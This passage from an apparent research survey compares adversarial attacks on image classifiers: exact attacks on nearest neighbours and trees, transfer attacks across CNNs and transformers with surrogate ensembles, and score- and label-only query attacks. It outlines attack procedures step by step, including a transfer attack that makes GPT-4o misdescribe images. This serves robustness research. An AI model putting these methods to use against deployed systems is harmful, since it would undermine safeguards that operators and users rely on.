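For k = 3 and k = 5, the gradient attack found slightly smaller perturbations than the other attack and took less than 1% of the time. For k = 1, Wang and colleagues' exact attack is a better choice than either because it took about 3 minutes for 100 images with a training set many times larger. The difference between the computers is too small to explain a gap between 3 minutes and 30 hours.

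The distances for k = 3 and k = 5 are only upper bounds, so the increase with k doesn't prove that a larger k is safer. Wang and colleagues attacked a classifier for 0s and 8s with k from 1 to 9. The average perturbation rose from 2.49 to 3.79, but the lower bound they could prove fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.18. The larger perturbations may be due to a more robust classifier or a less effective attack.

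Sitawarin and Wagner showed that a weak attack can make a classifier look robust. On all ten digits with k = 5, their 2019 attack on nearest neighbours needed an average perturbation of 3.32 and failed on 3% of images. Nearest neighbours therefore seemed more robust than an adversarially trained network, which the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled at 2.83. Their 2020 attack succeeded on every image at 2.19, which made nearest neighbours look less robust than the network. They also attacked three defences that apply nearest neighbours to a neural network's internal features, and none was more robust than the adversarially trained network.

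### How far the boundary is from an MNIST digit

Several of these studies measured ℓ2 distances on the full ten-digit task, so we can compare the classifiers directly. Zhang and colleagues supplied the figures for trees, Wang and colleagues the figure for k = 1, and Sitawarin and Wagner the rest.

| Classifier | Average ℓ2 length | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.018 | exact |
| Boosted trees | 0.043 | exact |
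| Boosted trees, robustly trained | 0.67 | exact |
| Convolutional network | 1.40 | Carlini–Wagner |
| Nearest neighbour, k = 1 | 1.49 | exact |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 5 | 2.19 | gradient attack |
| Convolutional network, adversarially trained | 2.83 | Carlini–Wagner |

The test images differ between studies, and distances found without an exact method are upper bounds, so the ranking of the nearest-neighbour classifiers and the undefended network is uncertain. But the perturbations needed to fool the undefended tree ensembles were less than a thirtieth as long as those needed for the undefended network, which is too large a gap for these differences to explain. The lack of a gradient didn't protect the trees, because an attacker with access to them can read their thresholds directly.

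Nearest neighbours also had a lower error rate than an undefended network under ℓ∞ attacks. At an ε of 0.1, Wang and colleagues' exact attack raised the error rate of a k = 1 classifier from 3.4% to 27.1%, while a gradient-based attack raised a convolutional network's from 1.1% to 81.7%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the error rates under attack were much closer, at 78.3% for nearest neighbours and 81.9% for the network, and nearest neighbours already misclassified 23.5% of the unaltered images. Wang and colleagues note that nearest neighbours are too inaccurate on harder datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for the comparison to be useful.

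The trees' position at the bottom of the table also depends on the data. MNIST pixels can change by tiny amounts, and many thresholds lie very close to black. Every feature in the Android data is 0 or 1, so an attacker has to add a whole feature to cross any threshold.

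## Transfer experiments between image network architectures

The transfer experiments between learning techniques used MNIST digits and very large perturbations. The broadest like-for-like comparison for networks that classify photographs is a February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one that attacked nearest neighbours). They ran more than a hundred attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. Unless stated otherwise, the surrogate is ResNet-50, the ℓ∞ limit is 16/255, and an untargeted attack takes ten steps of 1.6/255.

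The targets include eight ordinary networks, four convolutional (ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The benchmark also has five defences. One is an adversarially trained network, and another is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The other three are purifiers (HGD, NRP and DiffPure), which try to remove the perturbation before classification.

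The table gives success rates for five attacks. MEF was the strongest of the 27 attacks that change only how the attacker computes or uses the gradient.

| Attack | Gradients per image | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Iterative FGSM | 10 | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Momentum | 10 | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| Variance tuning | 10 × (N + 1) | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |
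| MEF | not reported | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% |

The iterative attack computes ten times as many gradients as FGSM and succeeds far more often against the surrogate, ResNet-50, but FGSM succeeds more often on all seven networks the attacker had not used. Success on the surrogate therefore predicts transfer poorly. The last three attacks are almost equally successful on ResNet-50, yet their success rates on ViT range from 14.5% to 68.4%.

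### Overfitting to the surrogate

The usual explanation is that the attack overfits to the surrogate, much as a classifier overfits when it learns details of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. The first gradient step follows a fairly coarse direction that many networks may share. Later steps refine the image against the loss surface of the surrogate, ResNet-50, and much of that refinement is useless against the target, VGG-16.

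The size of the perturbation may also contribute. FGSM moves almost every pixel value the full 16/255. The iterative attack moves a value that far only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. If seven steps raise a value and three lower it, the value changes by only 6.4/255. The iterative perturbation is therefore usually smaller in ℓ2, although both attacks have the same ℓ∞ limit. The benchmark doesn't separate this effect from overfitting.

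Momentum should help with both problems. At each step, the attacker divides the new gradient by its ℓ1 norm, adds it to a running total, and changes each pixel value according to the sign of the total. Suppose the scaled gradient entries for one pixel value are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4 in three successive steps. Without momentum, the attack would raise the value, lower it and raise it again. The running totals are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, so the momentum attack raises it every time. Momentum requires no extra gradients, and it raised the success rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%. However, the momentum attack beat FGSM by only about three percentage points on both VGG-16 and ViT, and it used ten times as many gradients.

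Variance tuning replaces the gradient at a single point with one that holds over a small region:

1. Pick N random points near the current image.
2. Compute the gradient at each point and take the average.
3. Subtract the gradient at the current image. The difference is the correction.
4. Add the correction to the gradient and use the result in the momentum attack.

The attack then follows directions that raise the loss throughout the neighbourhood and ignores those that raise it only at one point. With N = 20, ten steps take 210 gradients. MEF goes further and looks for an image whose lowest-loss neighbours still have a high loss. Researchers call such a region flat, because small changes to the image barely lower the loss. MEF also needs gradients at several sampled points per step.

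Several attacks newer than variance tuning performed worse. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM averaged success rates of 36.3% and 39.9% over all 13 targets, compared with 52.7% for variance tuning. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons in earlier papers, which often left out strong older attacks.

The averages also count images that a target would have misclassified without an attack. On the adversarially trained network, all 27 gradient methods scored between 39.7% and 49.7%. Adversarially trained ImageNet networks commonly misclassify a third or more of unaltered photographs, so the attacks probably did not cause most of these "successes".

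### Changing the input or adding surrogates

An attacker can also reduce overfitting by altering the image before computing each gradient. Gu and colleagues describe three early versions of this method, which the benchmark combines with momentum.

The diverse inputs method works as follows:

1. With a fixed probability, resize the current image to a random size and pad it back to a standard size. Otherwise leave it alone.
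2. Compute the gradient through this change, which gives a gradient for the original pixels.
3. Take an ordinary momentum step and draw a new random change for the next one.

The translation-invariant method optimizes a perturbation to work even if the image shifts by a few pixels. Different networks rely on different parts of an image, so a perturbation that depends on exact positions is unlikely to transfer. Computing a gradient for every shift would take many passes, but smoothing a single gradient with a filter has nearly the same effect.

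The scale-invariant method makes copies of an image by dividing its pixel values by 1, 2, 4 and so on, then averages the gradients from the copies. A network's loss usually changes little when the image gets darker, so each copy acts somewhat like an additional surrogate. The method requires computing one gradient per copy.

In an ensemble attack, the attacker uses several real surrogates instead. The attacker runs the image through each one, averages their probabilities, logits or losses, and follows the gradient of the result. Each step takes one gradient per surrogate. The benchmark's ensemble consists of its four convolutional networks, so the next table shows only targets outside the ensemble.

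| Method | Gradients in ten steps | ViT | Swin | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum alone | 10 | 14.5% | 28.1% | 13.3% |
| With diverse inputs | 10 | 27.5% | 45.3% | 19.9% |
| With translation invariance | 10 | 15.3% | 19.0% | 32.3% |
| With scale invariance | 10 × number of copies | 24.5% | 43.5% | 17.7% |
| With variance tuning | 10 × (N + 1) | 31.9% | 53.5% | 22.9% |
| With four surrogates | 40 | 32.2% | 65.3% | 20.6% |

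Random resizing was the most efficient method here. It nearly doubled the success rate on ViT without extra gradient computations, and it did slightly better than scale invariance, which needs several times as many. The smoothed gradient did worse than plain momentum on Swin but much better against DiffPure, perhaps because smooth perturbations are harder for a purifier to remove, so an attacker who doesn't know whether the target has a defence can't tell which of the two to choose.

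Wang and colleagues' results hardly support their conclusion that ensembles should weight their surrogates adaptively instead of averaging them equally. Equal averaging scored 66.8% across all 13 targets. AdaEA, which adapts the weights, scored 67.1%, and three other refinements scored 66.2%, 65.3% and 59.7%. MBA, which samples many variants of a surrogate after a single round of extra training, did better, at 74.1%.

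The strongest attack in the benchmark was OPS, which combines random image operations with random perturbations. Using only ResNet-50 to generate its adversarial examples, it fooled VGG-16 98.8% of the time, ViT 90.6% and DiffPure 88.9%. The benchmark gives no gradient count for OPS, so a comparison with the rates in the table can't assume equal computation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many recent attacks succeed by computing gradients on many copies of the image, and they ask future papers to report the overhead.

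Some attackers do most of the computation in advance by training a generator, a second network that produces the perturbation in one forward pass. This suits attacks on many images, since training takes the same amount of computation for ten images as for a million. One such attack, LTP, fooled VGG-16 99.8% of the time and ViT 53.5% of the time. *NAT* (2025) trained up to 40 generators, each aimed at a different neuron in VGG-16, and tried their outputs on the target in turn. It fooled seven transformers an average of 25.0% of the time with one try per image, 44.9% with 10 tries and 53.5% with 40. Each try is a query, so this is no longer a pure transfer attack.

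### Convolutional networks and transformers

*TESSER* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) used transformers as surrogates, with the same limit and number of steps as the benchmark. The first four rows below come from Wang and colleagues and the last four from Guesmi and Shafique.

| Surrogate | Target | Momentum | Variance tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 (convolutional) | 57.9% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 (convolutional) | 37.4% | 57.3% |
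| ResNet-50 | PiT (transformer) | 22.5% | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT (transformer) | 14.5% | 31.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | Inception-v3 (convolutional) | 31.7% | 43.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | ResNet-v2-152 (convolutional) | 29.4% | 42.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | PiT-B (transformer) | 34.5% | 48.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B (transformer) | 64.3% | 73.0% |

Under the momentum attack, examples made on ViT fooled convolutional networks about twice as often as examples made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT. The exact ratio means little because the two studies used different images, and Guesmi and Shafique kept only those that their surrogates classified correctly with high confidence. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found the same asymmetry with newer attacks. Examples made on ViT-B/16 with four of these attacks fooled Inception-v3 between 71.3% and 79.8% of the time, and every method did significantly worse in the opposite direction.

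The asymmetry in transfer may have more to do with the target than with transformers being better surrogates. ViT-B/16 is hard to fool even with examples made on some other transformers. With the momentum attack, examples made on PiT-B fooled it only 24.7% of the time, compared with 36.3% for Inception-v3. VGG-16 is easy to fool with examples made on almost any surrogate. In the benchmark, examples made on ViT with TGR, an attack designed for transformers, fooled VGG-16 80.3% of the time but PiT, another transformer, only 61.3%.

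Transfer success also depends on which transformer is used as the surrogate. In Guesmi and Shafique's tests of the momentum attack, CaiT-S/24 was the best of four surrogates against undefended convolutional networks, with an average success rate of 43.7%, compared with 29.0% for ViT-B/16. Their own attack, TESSER, rescales the gradient for each image patch according to how strongly the network responds to that patch, and blurs the image slightly before computing each gradient. These changes add almost no computation and raised the average to 58.8% with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and 83.3% with PiT-B. Guesmi and Shafique tuned several settings separately for each surrogate, which may account for some of the gain.

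Adversarial examples generated on convolutional networks now also transfer much better to transformers. OPS averaged 94.8% on the benchmark's four transformers. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports 86.5% on the same four types with examples generated on ResNet-50, against 72.8% for the best older method in its comparison. In medical imaging, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports transfer rates of 91.1% to 93.4% between transformers and 72% to 82.4% between convolutional networks.

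### Targeted attacks

Targeted examples transfer much less often than untargeted ones because both networks must classify the altered image as the same chosen class, such as a teapot. In an untargeted attack, the surrogate and the target can assign different wrong labels. A targeted attack therefore has to add features that both networks associate with the new class, as well as push the image away from features the two networks share.

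In the benchmark, targeted attacks take 300 steps, or at least 600 passes, compared with 20 passes for an ordinary ten-step attack. The surrogate may output the chosen label much earlier, but an image that has only just crossed the surrogate's decision boundary will probably not cross the target's. Cross-entropy loss doesn't help push the image further, because its gradient shrinks as the surrogate becomes more confident in the chosen class. Attackers can instead maximise that class's logit, which continues to provide a useful gradient.

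Even with 30 times as many steps, the same methods did far worse in the targeted test. DeCoWA, which warps the image elastically before computing each gradient, fooled VGG-16 on 98.7% of images and ViT on 59.8% without a target class, but its success rates fell to 20.7% and 7.2% with one. Another attack, SU, reached the target class on every image against ResNet-50, but on only 6.2% against VGG-16 and 0.9% against ViT. The simple four-network ensemble succeeded on at most 0.9% of images against each of the four transformers.

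L2T had the highest average success rate over all 13 targets, 56.6%, although it was designed for untargeted attacks. It reached the chosen class on 80.5% of images on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT. L2T learns a good combination of image transformations as the attack runs. On the adversarially trained network, OPS scored 45.2% and every other targeted attack scored 0.3% or less. Unlike the untargeted figures for this network, the OPS rate can't come from the network's ordinary mistakes, which would very rarely match the chosen class.

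### Ensembles of up to 64 surrogates

The benchmark's ensemble has only four members. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested ensembles of up to 64 surrogates, all public ImageNet classifiers, ranging from AlexNet and VGG to several kinds of transformer. The seven target models came from other families, including Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt. The attacks perturbed 100 photographs, with cat, car, ship, deer and bird as the target classes, under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, half the benchmark's.

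Simple averaging stopped working as they added surrogates. If four networks have gradient entries of 3, −2, 1 and −2 for a pixel, the average is zero and the attacker learns nothing about which way to change it. With up to 30 surrogates, Liu and colleagues found that such conflicts shrank the averaged gradient towards zero. They therefore used SSA-CWA, which visits the surrogates one after another:

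1. Make M copies of the image with randomly altered frequencies, and average the first surrogate's gradients over them.
2. Move the image slightly in that direction.
3. Repeat from the new position with the next surrogate, until all T of them have had a turn.
4. Use the total movement as the direction for one full step, then start again. The attack takes 40 full steps.

The success rate fitted the relation

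success rate = α log T + C,

where T is the number of surrogates. Liu and colleagues found that α depends on the target's architecture, while C also varies with the target class and the attack's settings. Each doubling of T adds the same number of percentage points. If one surrogate gave 20% and each doubling added 8 points, 64 surrogates would give 68%, and another 64 would be needed for the next 8 points.

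The average squared error of the fits was between 0.0023 and 0.0040, or a typical miss of about five or six percentage points. With few surrogates, the success rate also varied a lot depending on which ones were used. The line must eventually flatten, since the success rate can't exceed 100%. In the untargeted test, the trend was visible only after the limit was lowered to 2/255, because the rate otherwise soon reached 100%.

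If the surrogates are independent draws from the same distribution as the target, the gap between the attack's expected loss and the best possible loss provably shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Public ImageNet networks aren't independent draws, and the theorem doesn't predict a logarithmic success rate, so the evidence for the logarithmic relation is experimental.

Adding surrogates also raised the success rate against defended targets, by more than 20 percentage points on adversarially trained networks, more than 30 on DiffPure and more than 70 on HGD. None of the surrogates was adversarially trained.

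To attack models that describe images in words, Liu and colleagues replaced the classifiers with 12 public CLIP encoders. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its content. The attack moves the photograph's embedding towards that of a picture of the target class. The table shows how often GPT-4o, a commercial model released in 2024, then mentioned the target class in its description.

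| Limit | Cat | Bird | Ship | Deer | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 58% | 56% | 57% | 40% | 22% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 97% | 91% | 89% | 52% |

The paper's headline figure of over 90% applies to three of the five classes at the larger limit. The average is about 86%. The test is also lenient, because the description only has to mention the target class, and another language model judged whether it did. Under a stricter rule that rejects an attack if the description mentions noise or poor image quality, the rate at 8/255 was over 30% for most classes.

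The attack sends no queries to the target while it makes the examples, but it takes a lot of computation. Each image requires 40 × T × M gradients, where T is the number of surrogates. That is 40 × M for one surrogate and 2,560 × M for 64. If M were 20, 64 surrogates would require 51,200 gradients, more than the full Carlini–Wagner search on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues give no running times, and a gradient through a large CLIP encoder takes far longer than one through a small classifier. The number of gradients grows in proportion to T, while the success rate grows only with the logarithm of T, so going from 32 to 64 surrogates doubles the computation for the same gain as going from one to two.

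### Adversarially trained surrogates

Using a single better surrogate may take less compute than using a large ensemble. *Defense That Attacks* tested whether adversarial training makes a network a better surrogate. The researchers adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures and compared each with its ordinary version.

The experiments used four small networks as surrogates (DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny/16) and eight larger ones as targets, each with both kinds of training. The researchers made adversarial examples from 2,000 photographs with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Their attack, MIG, averages the gradient over 20 versions of the image, from nearly black to full brightness, and adds momentum. They estimate that it takes about seven times as long as 20-step PGD.

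The table gives the targets' average accuracy on the adversarial examples, so a lower figure means better transfer. Each average covers 32 pairs of networks.

| Surrogate's training | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Adversarially trained surrogates outperformed ordinary ones by about six percentage points on ordinary targets and 35 on adversarially trained targets. This advantage held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for transfer between the two. Attacks from ordinary surrogates transferred well mainly between closely related models, for example from DenseNet121 to DenseNet201 or from ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base.

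*Defense That Attacks* goes further than its evidence when it warns that widespread adversarial training could make the whole population of networks more vulnerable to transfer attacks. The researchers trained their networks to resist changes of up to 2/255 but attacked them at 16/255. Even at 5/255, none of the 36 networks kept more than 13% accuracy under 20-step PGD. An accuracy of 13.2% under a transferred attack at 16/255 therefore doesn't show that examples from other robust networks defeat the protection that adversarial training was supposed to give. The researchers would have had to run the transfer test at 2/255 to find that out.

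The comparison between surrogates still holds, because both kinds had the same limit, attack and targets. It's unclear whether networks trained to resist larger changes would be equally good surrogates. The benchmark offers some indirect support, since one of its strongest methods, DRA, retrains ResNet-50 so that its gradients better match the distribution of real images. Examples made with the retrained network fooled ViT 75.3% of the time and the adversarially trained network 70.8%, the highest rate on that network for any attack.

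The computation an attacker needs includes training the surrogate. Adversarial training on ImageNet takes considerably more computation than ordinary training, but the researchers promised to release all their models, and downloading one takes almost no computation.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) formalized the overfitting account by proving an upper limit on an adversarial example's expected failure against unseen targets. The limit depends on how badly the example does on the surrogates, how quickly it gets worse there when the image changes slightly, and how much the surrogates differ from the targets. Searching for flat regions and using varied surrogates should therefore improve transfer. The difference between surrogates and targets matters because models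 such as ResNet-50 and ViT differ in architecture and training, so standard theory, which assumes that surrogates and targets come from the same distribution, doesn't apply.

The benchmark fits this account fairly well. The two best gradient methods, MEF and PGN, both search for flat regions, and ensembles did much better than single surrogates. But flatness alone can't explain the results. GNP also penalises steep gradients, yet it fooled ViT only 16.9% of the time, hardly more than plain momentum. CWA, which looks for flat regions across an ensemble, fooled ViT 23.9% of the time, compared with 32.2% for simple averaging. MEF may owe much of its success to sampling many points per step, but only a comparison with equal numbers of gradients could show whether it does.

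A second explanation is that adversarial examples transfer when they disturb features that both networks use. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Danger Zone*, suggest that perturbations made on convolutional networks often exploit a reliance on texture that transformers don't share. *Defense That Attacks* explains the advantage of its robust surrogates in a similar way. On a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on the feathers and patches of background. This evidence is only a handful of illustrations, but Liu and colleagues similarly noticed that the perturbations themselves began to look like the target class as they added surrogates.

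OPS fooled ViT 90.6% of the time with examples made only on ResNet-50, so the two networks must share most of their weaknesses at this limit, even though simpler attacks on ResNet-50 rarely find them. Texture therefore can't be the whole reason for the gap between convolutional networks and transformers.

The clearest evidence for shared features comes from networks that inherited them from a backbone, a public network that many developers retrain for their own tasks. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) compares about 20,000 pairs of surrogate and target, using 352 such classifiers trained from 21 backbones on four datasets. It also introduces an attack that uses only the backbone. The attack runs PGD to make the backbone's representation of the altered image as different as possible from that of the original, without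 knowing the target's task or classes. It was more effective than a strong query-based attack and nearly as effective as an attack with full white-box access. Knowing the backbone's weights helped the attacker about as much as knowing everything else about how the developer had trained the target.

These accounts fit the one Demontis and colleagues tested on simpler classifiers, in which transfer depends on how closely the two models' gradients align. Networks with shared features should have better-aligned gradients, and averaging over nearby points or several surrogates should cancel the parts that don't align. All of these accounts explain average transfer rates, but a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, cited by Arakelyan and colleagues, found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example will fool an unseen target. An attacker who needs one specific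 image to work usually has to submit it to the target to find out whether it does.

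## Experiments that count queries to a hidden classifier

An attacker who can submit images to the target can use its outputs to guide the attack, with or without a surrogate. The main measure of effort is then the number of queries, which depends heavily on whether the target returns its probabilities (a score-based attack) or only the predicted label (a label-only attack).

### Estimating a gradient from scores

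With probabilities, an attacker can measure how the loss responds to each input value. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did this with finite differences. For input value i, the estimate is

gᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h,

where eᵢ is a change to value i alone and h is a very small step, 0.0001 in their experiments. If the loss is 0.42006 after raising a pixel value by h and 0.41994 after lowering it, the slope is 0.00012/0.0002, or 0.6.

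Computing a full gradient takes two queries per input value. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries, and ten steps of PGD would take about 3 million. With white-box access, one forward and one backward pass give the same gradient.

ZOO estimates the gradient for only 128 randomly chosen values at a time, changes those values, and then picks another 128. For ImageNet, it searches for a 32 by 32 perturbation and enlarges it to full size, which cuts the number of values to search from 268,203 to 3,072. The attack minimises the Carlini–Wagner penalty, but uses log probabilities instead of logits because the target doesn't return logits.

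ZOO's untargeted attacks fooled small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on every image. The average ℓ2 perturbations were 1.50 and 0.20, compared with 1.48 and 0.18 for the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. The paper gives no average query counts, but its settings allowed 768,000 queries per MNIST image for each of up to nine values of the constant c. ZOO fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 images within 384,000 queries per image, with perturbations about three times as large as Carlini–Wagner's. One targeted attack, which made the network classify a bagel as a grand piano, took about 3.9 million queries. Chen and colleagues had chosen that image because the untargeted attack had failed on it.

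### Random directions

Changing all the input values at once gives more useful information per query. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used natural evolution strategies (NES), which work as follows:

1. Draw a random direction u with an entry for every input value.
2. Query the target a short distance along u and the same distance the opposite way.
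3. Multiply u by the slope between the two results.
4. Repeat with new directions, and average.

Suppose the true gradient is (2, −1, 0.5) and the first direction is (1, 1, −1). The slope along it is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which contributes (0.5, 0.5, −0.5). A second direction, (1, −1, 1), has a slope of 3.5 and contributes (3.5, −3.5, 3.5). The average, (2, −1.5, 1.5), has the correct sign in all three coordinates, and PGD under an ℓ∞ limit uses only the signs. This took four queries, while finite differences would have needed six.

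In an image, a few random directions recover far less of the gradient. With 25 directions and Inception-v3's 268,203 values, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(25/268,203), or 0.01. But each estimate uses 50 queries instead of 536,406, so the attacker can take many steps. The errors in successive estimates mostly cancel out, while the small correct part adds up.

Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 on 1,000 images with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 (about 13/255) and a randomly chosen target class for each. They succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries. When the classifier returned only its top label and that label's probability, success fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624.

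### Random search with squares

The Square attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, doesn't estimate a gradient at all. Its ℓ∞ version works like this:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel in a stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a random square in the image and set the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε, with one sign per colour channel.
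3. Query the target. Keep the square if the correct class's lead over the best wrong class has shrunk, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

Each attempt takes one query. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses a first square that covers 80% of a 224 by 224 image. With that setting, the squares' sides shrink from 200 pixels to 13 during a full run. The attack works well partly because nearly every value stays at the edge of its allowed range, where successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually lie. Convolutional networks, with their small square filters, also seem especially sensitive to square patches.

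On three ImageNet networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues' Square attack used between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier ℓ∞ attack and succeeded more often. These averages cover only successful untargeted attacks. Gradient masking doesn't affect the Square attack, so on a network with masked gradients it found errors that AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks had missed.

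A more recent method, *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026), chooses directions by fitting a statistical model to the answers received so far. The model gives an expected slope and an uncertainty for every direction. Suppose the loss to be minimised has an expected slope of −2 ± 1 in one direction and −0.2 ± 0.1 in another. Both directions have a 97.7% chance of lowering the loss, but the first should lower it about ten times as fast. Some earlier methods treat the two as equally good, while GRAPE chooses the first. In black-box attacks, Suwandi and Yin report an average 5.4-fold speedup over the methods they compared it with.

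### Attacks that see only the label

Most small changes to an image leave its label unchanged, so the Boundary attack starts from an image that the target already mislabels and moves towards the original. At each step it tries a random change that brings the image closer, and keeps the change only if the label is still wrong. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) reports that the attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find minimal perturbations reliably on datasets such as ImageNet.

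Many of those queries go into proposals that the attack rejects and then ignores. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the rejections as information. (This is a different Chen from the one behind ZOO.) Their attack repeats a short cycle:

1. Search the line between a mislabelled image and the original for the boundary, halving the remaining interval with each query. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length.
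2. From the boundary, query many slightly altered copies in random directions.
3. Count each direction as +1 if its copy gets a wrong label and −1 if it gets the correct one. The average of the directions with these signs approximates the gradient.
4. Step along the estimate into the mislabelled region, then return to step 1.

The estimate works only near the boundary, because elsewhere all the copies would get the same label. It is also cruder than one based on scores. In the three-value example, both directions raise the score, so each counts as +1 and the average is (1, 0, 0). This takes two queries instead of four, but it gives only one correct sign and no information about the other two.

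*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that HopSkipJump did better than the Boundary attack against several defences on MNIST with the same number of queries. HopSkipJump can also save time by sending most of its queries in batches, whereas each step of the Boundary attack depends on the answer to the previous query.

### Query counts side by side

The next table compares the five attacks. The ZOO and NES rows come from the papers that introduced those attacks, the Square row from Djilani and colleagues, and the last two from Salmani and colleagues. The HopSkipJump count is an estimate from Salmani and colleagues' weighted query total, assuming that half the queries had the higher weight.

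| Attack and year of test | Answer and goal | Queries per image | Success | Limit or distance | Classifier | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, 2017 | scores, any wrong class | up to 384,000 | 88.9% | no limit, mean ℓ2 1.20 | Inception-v3 | no other row |
| NES, 2018 | scores, chosen class | median 11,550 | 99.2% | ℓ∞, 0.05 | Inception-v3 | label-only NES |
| NES, label only, 2018 | top label, chosen class | median 2.7 million | 90% | ℓ∞, 0.05 | Inception-v3 | NES |
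| Square, 2024 | scores, any wrong class | up to 1,000 | 16.1% | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | no other row |
| Boundary, 2017 | label, any wrong class | over 100,000 | not reported | no limit, ℓ2 | ImageNet networks | no other row |
| HopSkipJump, 2025 | label, any wrong class | about 6,700 | not reported | no limit, median ℓ2 2.24 | ImageNet network | no other row |

Only the two NES rows can be compared directly. Hiding the scores multiplied the median number of queries by more than 230, although the label-only test used 100 images instead of 1,000. To estimate the missing score, Ilyas and colleagues added random noise to many copies of the image and measured how often the classifier still gave the chosen label, so each estimate required many queries.

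The other rows differ in too many ways to rank the attacks. Square's low success rate comes from a defended target, a smaller ε and a tight query cap, and doesn't mean that it is weaker than ZOO. HopSkipJump and the Boundary attack keep shrinking a perturbation that already fools the classifier, so their query counts mean little without the final distance from the original input. The Boundary, ZOO and NES results date from 2017 and 2018, and attackers now need far fewer queries. According to Salmani and colleagues, label-only attacks have improved by one to three orders of magnitude since the Boundary attack.

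### What an average over successes hides

Many papers average the number of queries over successful attacks only, so an attack that fails on every difficult image can look very efficient. For example, *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) tested four existing score-based attacks on 1,000 images with a cap of 100 queries. The table shows the results for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The last column includes failures in the average, counting each as 100 queries, the smallest number it could have taken.

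| Attack | Success | Average queries, successes only | Average with failures at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGAttack | 22.2% | 16.1 | 81.4 |
| MCGAttack | 49.4% | 30.0 | 65.4 |
| AdvFlow | 5.8% | 32.3 | 96.1 |
| DifAttack | 17.2% | 46.4 | 90.8 |

CGAttack seems to need about half as many queries as MCGAttack, but it fooled the network on fewer than half as many images. Counting the failures puts MCGAttack ahead of CGAttack, and DifAttack ahead of AdvFlow.

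A curve of success against queries includes the failed attacks that an average over successes leaves out. It plots the share of all images fooled within each number of queries, so failures keep it below 100%. It also shows when one attack overtakes another. For example, one attack might fool a network on 60% of images within 100 queries and then stall, while another fools it on 20% within 100 queries and 95% within 5,000. The first has the lower average over successes, but it is better only for an attacker limited to few queries. If a paper reports just one number, a median that counts failures as larger than the query cap is safer than an average, provided that more than half the attacks succeed.

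Song and colleagues' results also show that the query count depends heavily on the architecture. MCGAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 82.6% of images, with an average of 4.2 queries per success. On the transformers Swin and DeiT, it succeeded on 23.8% and 26.6% of images, with averages of 31 and 35 queries. Its success rates were similarly low on Vision Mamba (32.1%) and MambaVision (20.9%), which use state-space layers, a newer design that processes image patches in sequence while updating a running summary. MCGAttack learns from surrogates before it sends its first query, so the query count leaves out much of the work of fooling ResNet-50. The learned starting point may also suit that network better than the others.

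In the same study, AdvFlow, CGAttack and DifAttack all succeeded more often on an older, adversarially trained Inception-v3 than on the undefended ConvNeXt, so adversarial training doesn't necessarily make an older network harder to attack than a newer, undefended one.

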